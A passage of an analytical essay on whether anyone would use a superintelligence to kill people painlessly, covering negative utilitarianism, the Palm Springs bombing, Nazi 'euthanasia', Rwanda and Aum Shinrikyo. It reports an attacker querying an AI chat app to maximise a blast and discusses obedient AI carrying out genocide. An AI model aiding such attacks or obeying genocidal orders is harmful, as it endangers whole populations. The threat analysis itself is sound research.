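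The pessimist is right that the ability to kill painlessly doesn't prove the ability to cure suffering. His argument about permanence is weaker, because an empty planet would also need guarding in case suffering evolved again. The theory does imply killing eight billion contented people to prevent one headache, but few real people would do it. Anyone with the slightest doubt also has good reason to try relief first, because he could change his mind after trying relief but not after killing everyone.

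People generally don't follow their theories to their conclusions as carefully as the reasoning so far assumes. Bartels (2006) found that people preferred helping 225 out of 300 to helping 230 out of 920, apparently because it came closer to solving the whole problem. Ending all suffering on Earth might appeal to someone for the same reason, even if the attempt risked causing much more suffering elsewhere.

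### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and wrecked the building. The clinic was closed, and its embryos were in storage elsewhere. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to promortalism, antinatalism and hostility to "pro-life" ideas. It summarizes his ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist. Pozzoli classifies him as an efilist because he wanted all life to end.

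Federal prosecutors charged a 32-year-old man from Washington state, who shared these views, with providing material support to terrorists, accusing him of sending the attacker materials for explosives. FBI officials said the two had met in antinatalist forums (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals*, 2025). The man was later also indicted for malicious destruction of property (Kent Reporter, *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*, 2025). He died in custody on June 24, 2025, before the case went to trial.

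Investigators also stated in the complaint that the attacker had asked an AI chat application about explosives in January, about four months before the bombing. A man who professed to want an end to suffering had thus already turned to an AI while preparing an attack, though this doesn't show that the answers told him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. According to Ding and colleagues, the exchange was mostly about how to make the blast as powerful as possible. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he asked how to spare anyone pain.

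Baumgartner notes the irony that the Palm Springs bomber, whose stated ideal was a peaceful death, caused so much injury and trauma. Compassion explains little of what he did. Pozzoli reports that he tried to livestream the bombing, imitated earlier attackers, and wanted attention for an ideology that hardly anyone had heard of. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) adds that he was angry that he had been brought into existence and, by his own account, had mental health problems.

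The bomber injured four strangers, though he could have promoted his views without hurting anybody. One could argue that he had no painless way to end all life and used what he had, but that would explain only why he attacked a single building instead of the whole world. His own death also caused his father pain. *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that the clinic's owner paid for the bomber's funeral because he saw the father as another victim, a man who had lost his son.

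A leading efilist on YouTube denounced the bombing the next day, and Pozzoli writes that nobody had previously linked efilism to extremist violence. But he found that several prominent efilists had excused violence, played it down or openly called for it. Reddit banned the main efilist forum after the attack, when it had more than 10,000 members. That suggests very roughly one attacker for every 10,000 people interested in the idea, although the forum may have included non-believers and missed some believers. Such a rate is low when the weapon is a car bomb, but it would be less reassuring if a single user of a superintelligence could kill everyone.

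The case also provides little evidence about believers who really are gentle. Someone who couldn't bear to hurt anyone would not have bombed a clinic, so the police would have had no reason to notice him.

### Health workers who claimed mercy

Nurses and doctors who murder patients are closer to the imagined mercy killer. They often have quiet ways to kill, they see suffering every day, and some say afterwards that they acted out of pity. *Serial Murder by Healthcare Professionals* (Yorker et al., 2006) found 90 prosecutions of health workers for serial murder since 1970, in 20 countries. Courts had convicted 54 of the defendants for a total of 317 deaths, but investigators suspected the same 54 people in 2,113 deaths.

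There seems to be no reliable figure for how often a killer's claim of mercy is true. The best-known claims fit the evidence poorly. Charles Cullen, a nurse who pleaded guilty to 29 murders in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, told investigators he wanted to spare very sick people further suffering, but some of his victims had been recovering. Donald Harvey, an orderly who pleaded guilty to dozens of killings in Ohio and Kentucky, also spoke of mercy, but he killed people outside the hospital too, including a neighbor.

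In 1998 the French nurse Christine Malèvre said that she had helped about thirty incurably ill patients to die, and much of the public at first supported her. Relatives then denied that the patients had asked to die, and in 2003 a court convicted her of murdering six of the patients.

Karl Beine, a German psychiatrist who has studied killings of patients for decades, thinks many of the killers confuse the patient's suffering with their own. In his view, they can't stand what they see, and the death relieves their own distress. If he is right, their pity may be sincere but not a response to what the patient wants or feels. Such a person would be dangerous with a superintelligence, because he could kill eight billion people without asking them and believe he was being kind.

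These cases probably make claims of mercy seem less credible than they are. A doctor who helps a dying patient die at the patient's request may never be investigated, and in some countries the law allows it. The people tried for serial murder are mostly those whose stories were already in doubt, and prosecutors have good reason to look for an uglier motive. So these cases can't show that mercy is never the real motive, but they do show that a killer's own word is poor evidence of it.

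### Whether a painless option would tempt more people

More people might be willing to kill everyone to end suffering if they could do it painlessly. Nobody has yet had a painless way to kill on a large scale, and some people who think that life should end may hold back mainly because they can't bear to cause agony. The apparent rarity of merciful mass killers today therefore doesn't show how many there would be if a painless method existed.

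Negative utilitarians' arguments give this worry some support. Several of Vinding's objections to killing concern pain, failed attempts and grieving families, and a perfect, painless killing would remove them all. Vinding has other objections, so he wouldn't necessarily change his mind, but a reader persuaded only by these would have no objection left. Strict negative utilitarians are a less obvious case because, as Smart noted, their theory might already justify a somewhat painful killing. The people most likely to be tempted are therefore those who share some of the theory's pessimism but also have an ordinary horror of hurting others.

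Experiments suggest that this horror is strong and depends partly on having the victim close by. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the man was out of sight in another room, 65 percent of the volunteers continued to the highest level. When he sat in the same room, 40 percent did, and when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate, only 30 percent did. The volunteers were obeying orders and hadn't set out to hurt anybody, so these percentages don't apply to someone planning an omnicide. But a person who gave the order to a superintelligence would be far away from the victims whether they suffered or not. That distance would weaken the person's inhibitions, and the promise of painlessness could remove much of what remained.

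But most people have stronger reasons not to kill than a dislike of causing pain. They think killing is wrong, they love particular people, and they want to go on living. Health care is a rough test of this. Tens of millions of nurses and doctors work with suffering people and could quietly end some of their lives, yet courts convicted only 54 of them in the 36 years that Yorker and colleagues studied. The true number of killers is certainly higher, because many such murders look like natural deaths, but even a hundred times as many would be a tiny fraction of the profession. The comparison is limited because nurses and doctors who kill risk prison, while nobody would be left to punish a person who killed everyone.

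We can also learn little from the test about people with extreme views, because hospitals don't knowingly hire them. Nobody has measured how many of them are held back only by the thought of causing agony. A survey would be hard to trust, since people can easily say they would press an imaginary button without meaning it, and anyone who did mean it would have good reason to lie. The police would also have more trouble finding people in this group than the Palm Springs attacker, who had posted videos of his explosives experiments, because someone waiting for a painless method has no reason to practice with a violent one.

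## States and groups that commit genocide

Individuals who claim to kill out of mercy have murdered dozens of people each, or at most hundreds. States and organized movements have murdered millions, so they are more obvious candidates to misuse a superintelligence for mass killing. But one could argue that they would have no use for *painless* killing.

A group that commits genocide intends to outlive its victims, whom it usually treats as enemies or as a contamination, so it doesn't see their pain as a drawback. It may even want the pain, because terror makes other members of the hated group flee, and humiliation is part of the punishment. Such groups also haven't needed advanced technology. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organized the murder of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days, or about 5,000 people a day. The killers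 mostly used simple hand weapons. Estimates of the Tutsi death toll range from around 200,000 to more than a million.

Cruelty was common in these killings. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) lists torture and sexual violence among the acts that made up the genocide. In *In the Shadow of Auschwitz*, Brewing argues that the apparent objectives of German massacres of Polish civilians do not fully explain their excesses.

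But not every killer wanted cruelty. *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024) describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged Hamburg men who shot Jews in occupied Poland. Some became eager killers. A larger group killed when their officers assigned them to but didn't look for opportunities, and a small group refused or found ways out. Daniel Goldhagen saw less variety. According to the New York Review of Books, he held that anti-Semitism led virtually all Germans to want Jews dead and to kill them with "enthusiastic cruelty" when they got the chance. The larger group in Browning's account would presumably have killed painlessly if their government had asked them to. So the argument depends mostly on what the people in charge want, and the Nazi leadership sometimes claimed to want painless killing.

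### A program that called murder mercy

In October 1939 Hitler signed a document authorizing certain doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they considered incurable. Friedlander explains in *From Euthanasia to the Final Solution* that the doctors feared prosecution for murder, and that the program's managers used the document to win them over. Staff at six killing centers murdered 70,273 disabled adults between January 1940 and August 1941, by the program's own count. Postwar prosecutors thought the true figure was at least 80,000. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* says the program also killed at least 10,000 children, and gives historians' estimate of 250,000 deaths for the whole program, which continued until the end of the war.

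Viktor Brack, who managed the killings day to day, claimed that they rested on an "ethical principle of sympathy". The American writer Michael Straight replied that the victims "were not killed for mercy" but because they could no longer work for their food and the army needed their hospital beds. JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy organization, reproduces both Brack's defense and Straight's reply.

The program's paperwork supports Straight. Someone acting out of mercy would at least have needed to know whether a patient was suffering, but the questionnaires asked whether each patient could do productive work. One of the doctors who decided which patients would die got through 2,058 cases in under three weeks while also running a large hospital, which left about five minutes for each. A statistician calculated that the first 70,273 deaths would save Germany 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years,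 and worked out the savings in meat and sausage separately. Friedlander found that the organizers had murdered Jewish patients as a group, whatever their condition, though after the war they argued that a merciful death was a benefit that Jews had not deserved.

The deaths were not painless either. One witness at a killing center believed the victims felt nothing. Another, who looked through a window and vomited afterwards, could not imagine that it was "completely without pain". Friedlander thinks the second account was probably more accurate. Many institutions also starved patients to death.

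Their families suffered too. Officials persuaded parents to hand over disabled children by promising new treatments, then killed the children and invented causes of death. In November 1940 Flora Tauber, a mother in Vienna, received a letter claiming that her son had died in an asylum in occupied Poland. She wrote back about his burial and later asked for a plaque on his grave. The program's office in Berlin, which actually wrote the replies, advised her to wait until the war was over.

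Nazi leaders apparently discussed how to make the deaths gentle. Karl Brandt, Hitler's doctor, testified that Hitler had asked him which way of killing was "more humane". Brandt was on trial and had a motive to say so, but some of the organizers may have believed they were killing humanely. If so, the belief didn't make them gentler elsewhere. At least ninety members of the program's staff went on to work at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, the camps in occupied Poland built to murder Jews, where, Friedlander writes, sadism and torture reached "previously unimaginable proportions".

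### Sparing the killers

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, special units shot huge numbers of Jews and other civilians there. For *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed a former army psychiatrist who had treated many of the shooters. The army psychiatrist estimated that 20 percent of the shooters developed severe anxiety, nightmares or tremors. About half of these men complained mainly that the work was unpleasant, while the other half seemed to have moral doubts. The percentage is uncertain because it is one doctor's recollection, and he saw the men who sought treatment. But Nazi leaders clearly knew about the problem. An SS general told Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that the shootings would turn their men into "either neurotics or savages".

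The regime therefore moved much of the killing into closed camps. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, later explained that shooting the expected number of people would have placed "too heavy a burden on the SS men", especially because of the women and children. Lifton also reports that Himmler is said to have fallen ill while watching a mass shooting and then ordered "more humane" killing. Another reason for the move, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, was that the SS and police lacked the manpower to shoot all the Jews in the newly conquered areas at once. Friedlander adds that the shootings were far too public.

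Russell examined what Nazis of various ranks meant when they called a way of killing humane, and found four main wishes:

- The victims should not know that they are about to die.
- The killers should not have to touch, see or hear them dying.
- The bodies should show no signs of violence.
- Death should be instantaneous.

Two of these, the victims' ignorance and an instant death, could reflect concern for them. The SS man Heinrich Hesse recalled that before he shot a young Jewish woman, he lied to her so that she would not "suffer fear of death". Russell accepts that such concern was part of the explanation. But unsuspecting victims were also easier to control, and they didn't beg for their children's lives like the mothers Höss said he could never forget.

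When the victims' comfort conflicted with the killers', the Nazi regime put the killers first. It came to prefer gassing to shooting, even though gassing was slower and the victims often still realized what was about to happen. Gassing kept most of the German staff away from the dying. A regime that cared most about a quick death would not have switched. Nazi leaders wanted killing that was quiet and easy on their own people, and they called it humane because it felt humane to them.

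This preference may have increased the number of deaths. Russell argues that without methods that seemed gentler, more men would have refused to kill and fewer victims would have died. It is hard to be sure, because the shooters had murdered some 1.4 million Jews, by Lifton's figure, despite their distress. Men also got used to killing. Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, quotes a 1941 letter in which a German police secretary told his wife that his hand had trembled at the first truckload of victims, but that he was aiming calmly by the tenth.

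### How many killers a genocide needs

A state that wants to kill hundreds of thousands of people has always needed many helpers. Rogall, a Stockholm University researcher, puts the toll in Rwanda at about 800,000 and argues that the killers could reach it so quickly only because ordinary civilians joined in enormous numbers. Earlier guesses at their number ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been nearly every Hutu adult.

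Straus, a political scientist, tried to replace these guesses with a calculation. In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 Rwandan prisons, choosing them at random where he could from those who had confessed and been sentenced. He asked how many people had taken part in their attack and how many localities the attackers came from, which he thought the prisoners had little reason to lie about. He avoided asking for names. His unit was the *cellule*, Rwanda's smallest administrative area.

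1. The 166 prisoners who could answer both questions described attacks with an average of 22 people from each cellule.
2. Straus judged that genocide took place in 133 of the country's 145 communes, or districts. With 44 cellules in each, that makes 5,852 cellules and 128,744 attackers.
3. The same people did not attack every day, so he raised the number per cellule to between 30 and 35. He also added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen. This gave between 185,560 and 214,820 people.
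4. In 11 communes there were few Tutsi, or rebel forces arrived early. Lowering the figure there brought the total to between 178,300 and 207,560.

Straus rounded this to between 175,000 and 210,000 people, or 14 to 17 percent of the country's adult Hutu men. The weakest step is the increase from 22 to between 30 and 35, which he based on his general impression from fieldwork. It accounts for between a quarter and more than a third of the total. He also had to assume that local leaders mobilized people in much the same way across the country. As a check, he used the acquittal rate to estimate that about 89,000 of the 110,000 people in prison were guilty, and supposed that roughly as many other guilty people were dead, abroad or still free. That produces a similar total, though the number outside prison is also a guess.

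The killing was also probably less evenly shared than the number of participants suggests. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. At that rate, 180,000 ordinary participants would account for 126,000 of 500,000 deaths. The other 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers and the most zealous civilians, would then have killed about 19 people each. Straus offers these numbers only as an illustration, and the prisoners may have understated what they did. But the numbers suggest that a genocide could continue even if many reluctant men refused to take part, provided that the willing minority kept killing.

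### What happened when people refused

Many German perpetrators said after the war that they would have been killed if they had refused to kill. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, found 85 documented cases of Germans who refused to take part in killing civilians or prisoners, and the regime executed none of them for it. In 49 cases (57.6 percent), they suffered no bad consequences. By 1995 he had found 135 cases and still no executions, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*. These cases come largely from the records of postwar investigations, in which any men killed for refusing could not have testified. But Browning points out that no defense lawyer in hundreds of trials could document a case of the terrible punishment that their clients said they had feared.

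The Nazi regime was harsher towards men who encouraged others to refuse. Nikolaus Hornig, a lawyer serving as a police officer, refused to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners and told his men that the order was criminal. He spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald concentration camp, mainly because he had taught his unit that the law allowed them to disobey. In Rwanda, refusing could be far more dangerous, and attackers killed some Hutu who refused.

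Refusing seldom saved the intended victims. Bernhard Griese, a police commander, traveled to his headquarters to get an order that kept his men out of a massacre. While he was away, the security service shot the 365 Jews itself. Another officer, Albert Battel, used his troops to shelter between 80 and 100 Jews from the SS in the Polish city of Przemyśl, but he eventually had to give them up. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of Battalion 101 did not kill, although their commander had let men opt out. The rest were enough to carry out the killings. The Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men*, an interview with Browning, puts the battalion's toll at 38,000 Jews shot and another 45,000 deported.

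Leaks had more effect than refusals. The "euthanasia" program was secret, but too many patients died suddenly, and the staff who forged the records made mistakes. The bishop of Münster condemned the killings in a sermon on August 3, 1941, and later that month Hitler halted the program's killing centers. Doctors and nurses then continued the killings in ordinary hospitals, where the deaths were easier to hide. About 180,000 of the program's estimated 250,000 victims died outside the killing-center phase that Hitler halted.

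The need for human helpers has usually slowed genocides, or forced perpetrators to hide them, rather than preventing them. Delay still helps because it gives some victims time to escape and other countries time to intervene.

### What obedient machines would change

A ruler who controlled a superintelligence that would carry out any order could use it to direct machines that never refused, deserted or told outsiders about the killings. A few people at the top could then attempt a genocide like Rwanda's, which had nearly 200,000 perpetrators.

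A superintelligence could help with secrecy even more than with manpower. If each participant has one chance in 10,000 of warning the outside world, the chance that none of 200,000 people does so is about two in a billion. With 100 participants, it is 99 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they wouldn't, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. A superintelligence would also make fewer clerical mistakes than the forgers in Berlin, but the disappearance of a million people would be hard to explain even with perfect forgeries.

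Victims would also be easier to find. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, would probably require mass surveillance. A government that had collected surveillance data for its weapons could use it to identify members of a minority.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons doubt that human soldiers are much of a safeguard. Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and stays calm, when bias, fear and exhaustion distort real decisions in combat. He expects machines eventually to obey the laws of war better than people ever have. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* adds that soldiers follow memorized rules rather than weighing the ethics of each killing. This seems a reasonable defense of using machines in a lawful war. Genocide is different because the order itself is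 a crime, and whether a machine refused it would depend on whether it put the law or its owner first. By contrast, *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons repeat a process seen in earlier genocides, in which people are sorted into categories and killed without emotion, and nobody is clearly responsible.

This danger could arise before superintelligence does. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks one person with small armed robots could kill many thousands of people. A state might therefore replace many of its human killers with AI much simpler than a superintelligence, although it would probably still need people to plan the operation and maintain the machines.

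Obedient machines might make genocide worse for the victims. The Nazi leadership looked for methods that seemed gentler largely because killing distressed the men who carried it out. That has been the strongest practical reason for a genocidal state to care how its killings looked, and it would mostly disappear if machines did the killing. Secrecy would still be a reason to kill quietly, and some leaders might still want to think of themselves as humane.

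### Genocide, omnicide or domination

People who worry about the misuse of AI sometimes argue that misuse is more likely to lead to genocide than to human extinction. History supports this view, since many states have tried to destroy a people but none has tried to destroy humanity. Genocide is also technically easier, because a regime that killed only half of a minority would still have committed it.

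The usual reply is that a ruler with so much power would not need to kill. He could disarm his rivals, take the land and resources he wanted, and keep other nations too weak to threaten him. Some genocides were driven partly by fear, as in Rwanda, where the government was fighting a rebel army. A ruler whom nobody could challenge would have less to fear. Killing a submissive population would also deprive him of its labor.

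This plausibly describes what such a regime would do first, but it is less convincing as a reason to think the killing would never come. The disabled patients whom the Nazis murdered were completely in the state's power and threatened nobody. Usefulness did protect some prisoners. Friedlander notes that a related operation, which killed selected concentration camp inmates, ended at most sites in 1943 because the regime needed their labor. But a superintelligence that could run factories and farms would make human labor much less valuable, and the calculation of money and food saved would then favor killing anyone the regime disliked.

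A regime might also destroy a people without killing anybody. Russell describes Nazi research into secret mass sterilization, which would have let a group die out while its living members worked as slaves. The chief doctor of the SS called this the "perfect solution". Mass sterilization would still have been genocide, because the legal definition includes measures intended to prevent births within a group, and it would have caused terrible suffering. But the example weakens the case that a state seeking a bloodless way to destroy a people would have to look for a painless way to kill them.

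A regime with unchallengeable power wouldn't have to decide immediately whether to dominate a minority or kill it. One ruler might be content to dominate it for decades, and his successor might then decide to kill it.

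## Terrorists, doomsday groups and lone attackers

Terrorists usually attack some people to frighten others into a concession, such as withdrawing an army, freeing prisoners or giving up territory. A killing that frightened nobody would not serve this purpose, nor would one that left no survivors to make the concession. A genocidal state, by contrast, can kill in secret and still achieve its aim, because it wants certain people gone.

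### An audience for the killing

According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), Brian Michael Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, told a 1975 meeting at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." Experts were then starting to ask whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons, and Jenkins thought it unlikely. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) argued that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population, and that hoaxes and minor incidents were more plausible. The Los Angeles Times (1985) later reported much the same view from him.

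The groups of the time fitted his description. Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the well-known groups of 1975, including the Irish Republican Army and Italy's Red Brigades, had killed in large numbers. Almost 20 years later Bruce Hoffman, who had worked under Jenkins at RAND, challenged the formula.

Jenkins later revised his earlier view in *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), writing that many terrorists now want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on September 11, 2001. He thought earlier terrorists had held back partly because of their morality and self-image, and partly because a massacre could split the group, put off its supporters or provoke a crackdown. Long and brutal conflicts weakened this restraint. The more squeamish members left, it took more deaths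 to make the news, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programs.

The revised formula drops the claim about the number of dead but keeps the claim that terrorists want an audience. Jenkins thought jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary. Yet even they argued about whether they could accept Muslim casualties and whether beheadings were counterproductive, so they still cared what some people thought of them.

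An attack that was painless only in the narrow sense could work as terrorism. If everyone in a large city died in their sleep, the rest of the world would be terrified. But a terrorist would have little reason to insist on painlessness, and visible suffering would probably frighten people more. A painless method might help the group a little in keeping squeamish members and supporters, but supporters who recoil from a massacre presumably do so mostly because of the deaths.

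A terrorist's audience doesn't have to be human. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) suggest in *Existential Terrorism* that someone who killed every human might be sending a message to God, nature, a future species or aliens. An attacker who believed in such an audience could kill everyone without defeating his own purpose.

### Two conditions for wanting omnicide

In *Agential Risks*, Torres sets two conditions for anyone who would deliberately cause human extinction. The person must not care about surviving it, and must want every other human dead. Torres calls the first condition being suicidal, but a ninety-year-old with a month to live might meet it without wanting to die. The second condition excludes far more people, including most suicide bombers, who accept their own deaths but want their group to survive.

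Torres sorted the possible culprits into five types:

- A superintelligence with goals of its own.
- "Idiosyncratic actors", who have some private grievance, such as school shooters.
- Ecoterrorists, who think the planet would be better off without people or without industry.
- Religious terrorists, especially those who expect the end of the world and want to help it along.
- Rogue states, which Torres thought more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to cause extinction.

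These types mostly describe motives. A later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), instead distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Motive and aim are largely independent, so two people who both want to save the planet may disagree about whether humanity should survive. The Unabomber attacked people he associated with modern technology and wanted to end industrial society, but in Torres's view he did not want to die or to kill everyone else.

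Of these four aims, only extinction is compatible with fully painless killing, because the others involve war or leave survivors to suffer. So painless omnicide would not serve the aims of most people in Torres's typology, including some who would welcome billions of deaths.

### Whether anyone has met both conditions

In 2016, Torres reported that no notable group had wanted both to kill itself and to kill the rest of humanity. Some doomsday groups had directed their violence at themselves. In 1997, 39 members of the American group Heaven's Gate took their own lives because they believed they would board a spacecraft, but they did not try to kill everyone else. Other groups had wanted to destroy their enemies and survive.

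Torres's *Agential Risks* lists the Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like omnicide. Four months later, in *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres used it as an example of a group that would defeat its own aims by using weapons of total destruction, because it wanted Muslim control of the Middle East. The second judgment seems better. *Who shapes global risk* cites work by Justin Meggitt, who warned in 2020 that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces false alarms. Groups like the Islamic State argue internally about their prophecies, and they talk about the end of the world more or less often depending on how recruitment is going.

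Torres returned to the question in two 2018 papers, one of them a survey of people who had voiced a wish to kill humanity or destroy civilization. *Who shapes global risk* summarizes both papers, and three of its examples help to check the earlier finding.

James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, is a weak example of an omnicidal person. He wanted an apocalyptic race war to start because he believed that Christ would return only after one. But one side in a race war expects to win, and it is hard to see why he would have wanted his own side dead.

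The Gaia Liberation Front is a better example. Its declared mission is to eliminate all humans for the sake of the Earth, which would logically include its own members. That makes it a counterexample to the 2016 finding, if it counts as a notable group. It isn't known to have killed anybody, and it is unclear whether it ever had more than a handful of members.

The third example is one of the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. He had written in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, and he died in the attack. He nominally met both conditions, as did the Palm Springs bomber, who wanted all life to end and died in his own explosion. The finding therefore holds fairly well for groups but not for individuals.

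Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or private beliefs. Members of a group have to share the wish, and the two argue that far fewer beliefs can persuade several people that everyone should die. They found three candidates: the belief that the world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism. Even these tend to allow for some survivors. RISE, a small radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with its own members.

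The authors hadn't seen any violent group explicitly adopt negative utilitarianism. They judged the likelihood of terrorists destroying humanity or civilization to be "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. Part of their reasoning was that such an attack would currently be much harder for one person than for several. That reason would no longer hold if one person could have a superintelligence do the work of a whole team.

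A survey of people who have voiced omnicidal wishes can also make the threat look larger or smaller than it is. As Knutsson pointed out to Torres, it leaves out anyone whose morality implies killing everyone but who has not said so. This omission especially matters for painless killing, because a person who wanted nobody to be afraid would have to keep quiet.

But many people say such things and do nothing. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant millions of people would die, but he worked as a fisherman and died in 2020 at 87. Belief that the end is near is no better a predictor of who will act. Torres cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 percent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Very few of them have tried to hasten the end.

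### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the strongest evidence against the view that terrorists don't want mass death. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who talked constantly about the end of the world.

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in 1984. He mixed Buddhist and Hindu teachings with the Christian idea of Armageddon, which he expected to be a third world war. According to Torres, the group taught that people with "great karma" and those Aum protected would survive. Asahara and 24 of his followers ran for parliament in 1990, and all lost. In November 1989, before the election, members had murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and their baby son. Kallenborn and Ackerman nonetheless place the group's turn to violence after the election defeat.

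Asahara, Aum's leader, also taught that killing could be a kindness. He took a Tibetan Buddhist term for guiding a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth and applied it to murder. A person who went on living would accumulate bad karma, he said, so an enlightened master who had him killed was helping him. Yet Asahara showed no interest in gentle deaths, and his doctrine gave him little reason to, because the supposed benefit came in the next life.

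Followers who joined Aum's communes handed over everything they owned, and the group also ran businesses, including a chain of discount computer shops. Some estimates put its wealth as high as a billion dollars. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed many more in Russia. Its members included young graduates in physics, chemistry and biology from some of Japan's best universities, and Asahara put several of them in charge of making weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that the group sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes.

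The results were terrible but fell far short of these ambitions. The group's attempts to spread disease seem to have harmed nobody. In June 1994, members released poison in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule against Aum in a land dispute. Seven people died at the time, and an eighth, who never recovered from her injuries, died in 2008. The attack on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995 killed thirteen people, by the count Kallenborn and Ackerman use, and injured thousands. In 2004 a court sentenced Asahara to death for 27 killings in all.

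Jenkins mentions a 1985 poll in which most experts predicted chemical terrorism by the end of the century. They were right, but the consequences of the Tokyo attack were less severe than people had imagined.

Researchers disagree about whether Aum wanted to end humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Asahara came to believe his group had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed several members after the subway attack, some of them in prison. He concluded that they expected outsiders to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan, according to *Who shapes global risk*. The two accounts may describe different people, since ordinary members didn't necessarily know what the leadership intended. Prisoners also have good reason to play down their plans. But on either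 account Aum expected survivors, including Asahara, so it met neither of Torres's conditions. The subway attack itself was meant only to disrupt a police raid that the leaders had heard was coming.

Aum's failure had a lot to do with the way Asahara ran it. He gave important jobs to the people he trusted most, who weren't always the most competent. He lost interest in projects and started new ones. His followers believed he was infallible, and the group had murdered members who tried to leave, so few people would tell him that a weapon didn't work. Secrecy made this worse because the scientists couldn't ask outside experts for help, and several of them were working far beyond anything they had done as students. In March 1995, they also had only a couple of days to prepare.

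Japanese police gave Aum Shinrikyo more time to operate because they were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. After the Matsumoto attack, they suspected an innocent local man, the husband of the victim who died in 2008.

A superintelligence would remove some of these obstacles. It could supply expertise so that the group didn't have to consult outsiders, and if its developers had made it honest, it would tell its user when a plan was bad. It might not help if the leader refused to listen. But Aum is better evidence that a rich and murderous group can fail through incompetence than that a more competent one would kill painlessly. A more capable Aum would probably have started the war Asahara was predicting.

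### Attackers who want to be seen

Since 2025 the FBI and the US Justice Department have used the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society as a whole and want to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. This broad category includes members of 764, an online network that pressures children into hurting themselves and trades the recordings for status. These members want the children to feel pain, so they would have no use for painless killing.

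Nihilistic violent extremism also includes attackers who seem to want fame above all. On May 18, 2026, two teenagers killed three men at the Islamic Center of San Diego and then died. They had met online, streamed the shooting live to an online group, and were imitating the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The police investigated the shooting as a hate crime, and descriptions of the motive include both neo-Nazism and nihilistic violent extremism. Attackers given the latter label can still have preferences about who dies. According to the authorities, the two had planned to attack a Messianic synagogue and Black high-school students next.

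The shooting at a Catholic church in Minneapolis in August 2025, which killed two children, was less selective. A federal prosecutor said the attacker had expressed hatred of almost every group imaginable, and the city's police chief said the attacker had wanted notoriety.

Such attackers come closer to Torres's two conditions than any terrorist organization. They often expect to die, and some say everyone else should die too. But they need witnesses, and none would be left if a superintelligence killed everyone at the same moment. A killer who imitates earlier killers hopes that later ones will imitate him, and some online communities rank mass murderers by the number of people they killed.

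Revenge has the same difficulty. Torres argues that the Columbine killers would have pressed a button that destroyed the world, to take revenge on bullies and show everyone who was in charge. Perhaps they would have. But victims who died instantly, without knowing that anything had happened, would not learn who was in charge, and a person who wanted revenge would presumably prefer his victims to know about it.

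Not everyone who hates the world wants to be famous. Someone might be satisfied just to know, in the last few minutes of his life, that he was about to kill everyone. It would be foolish to assume that no such person exists. He wouldn't care whether the killing was painless, though it might be if the fastest method available to a superintelligence happened to cause no pain.

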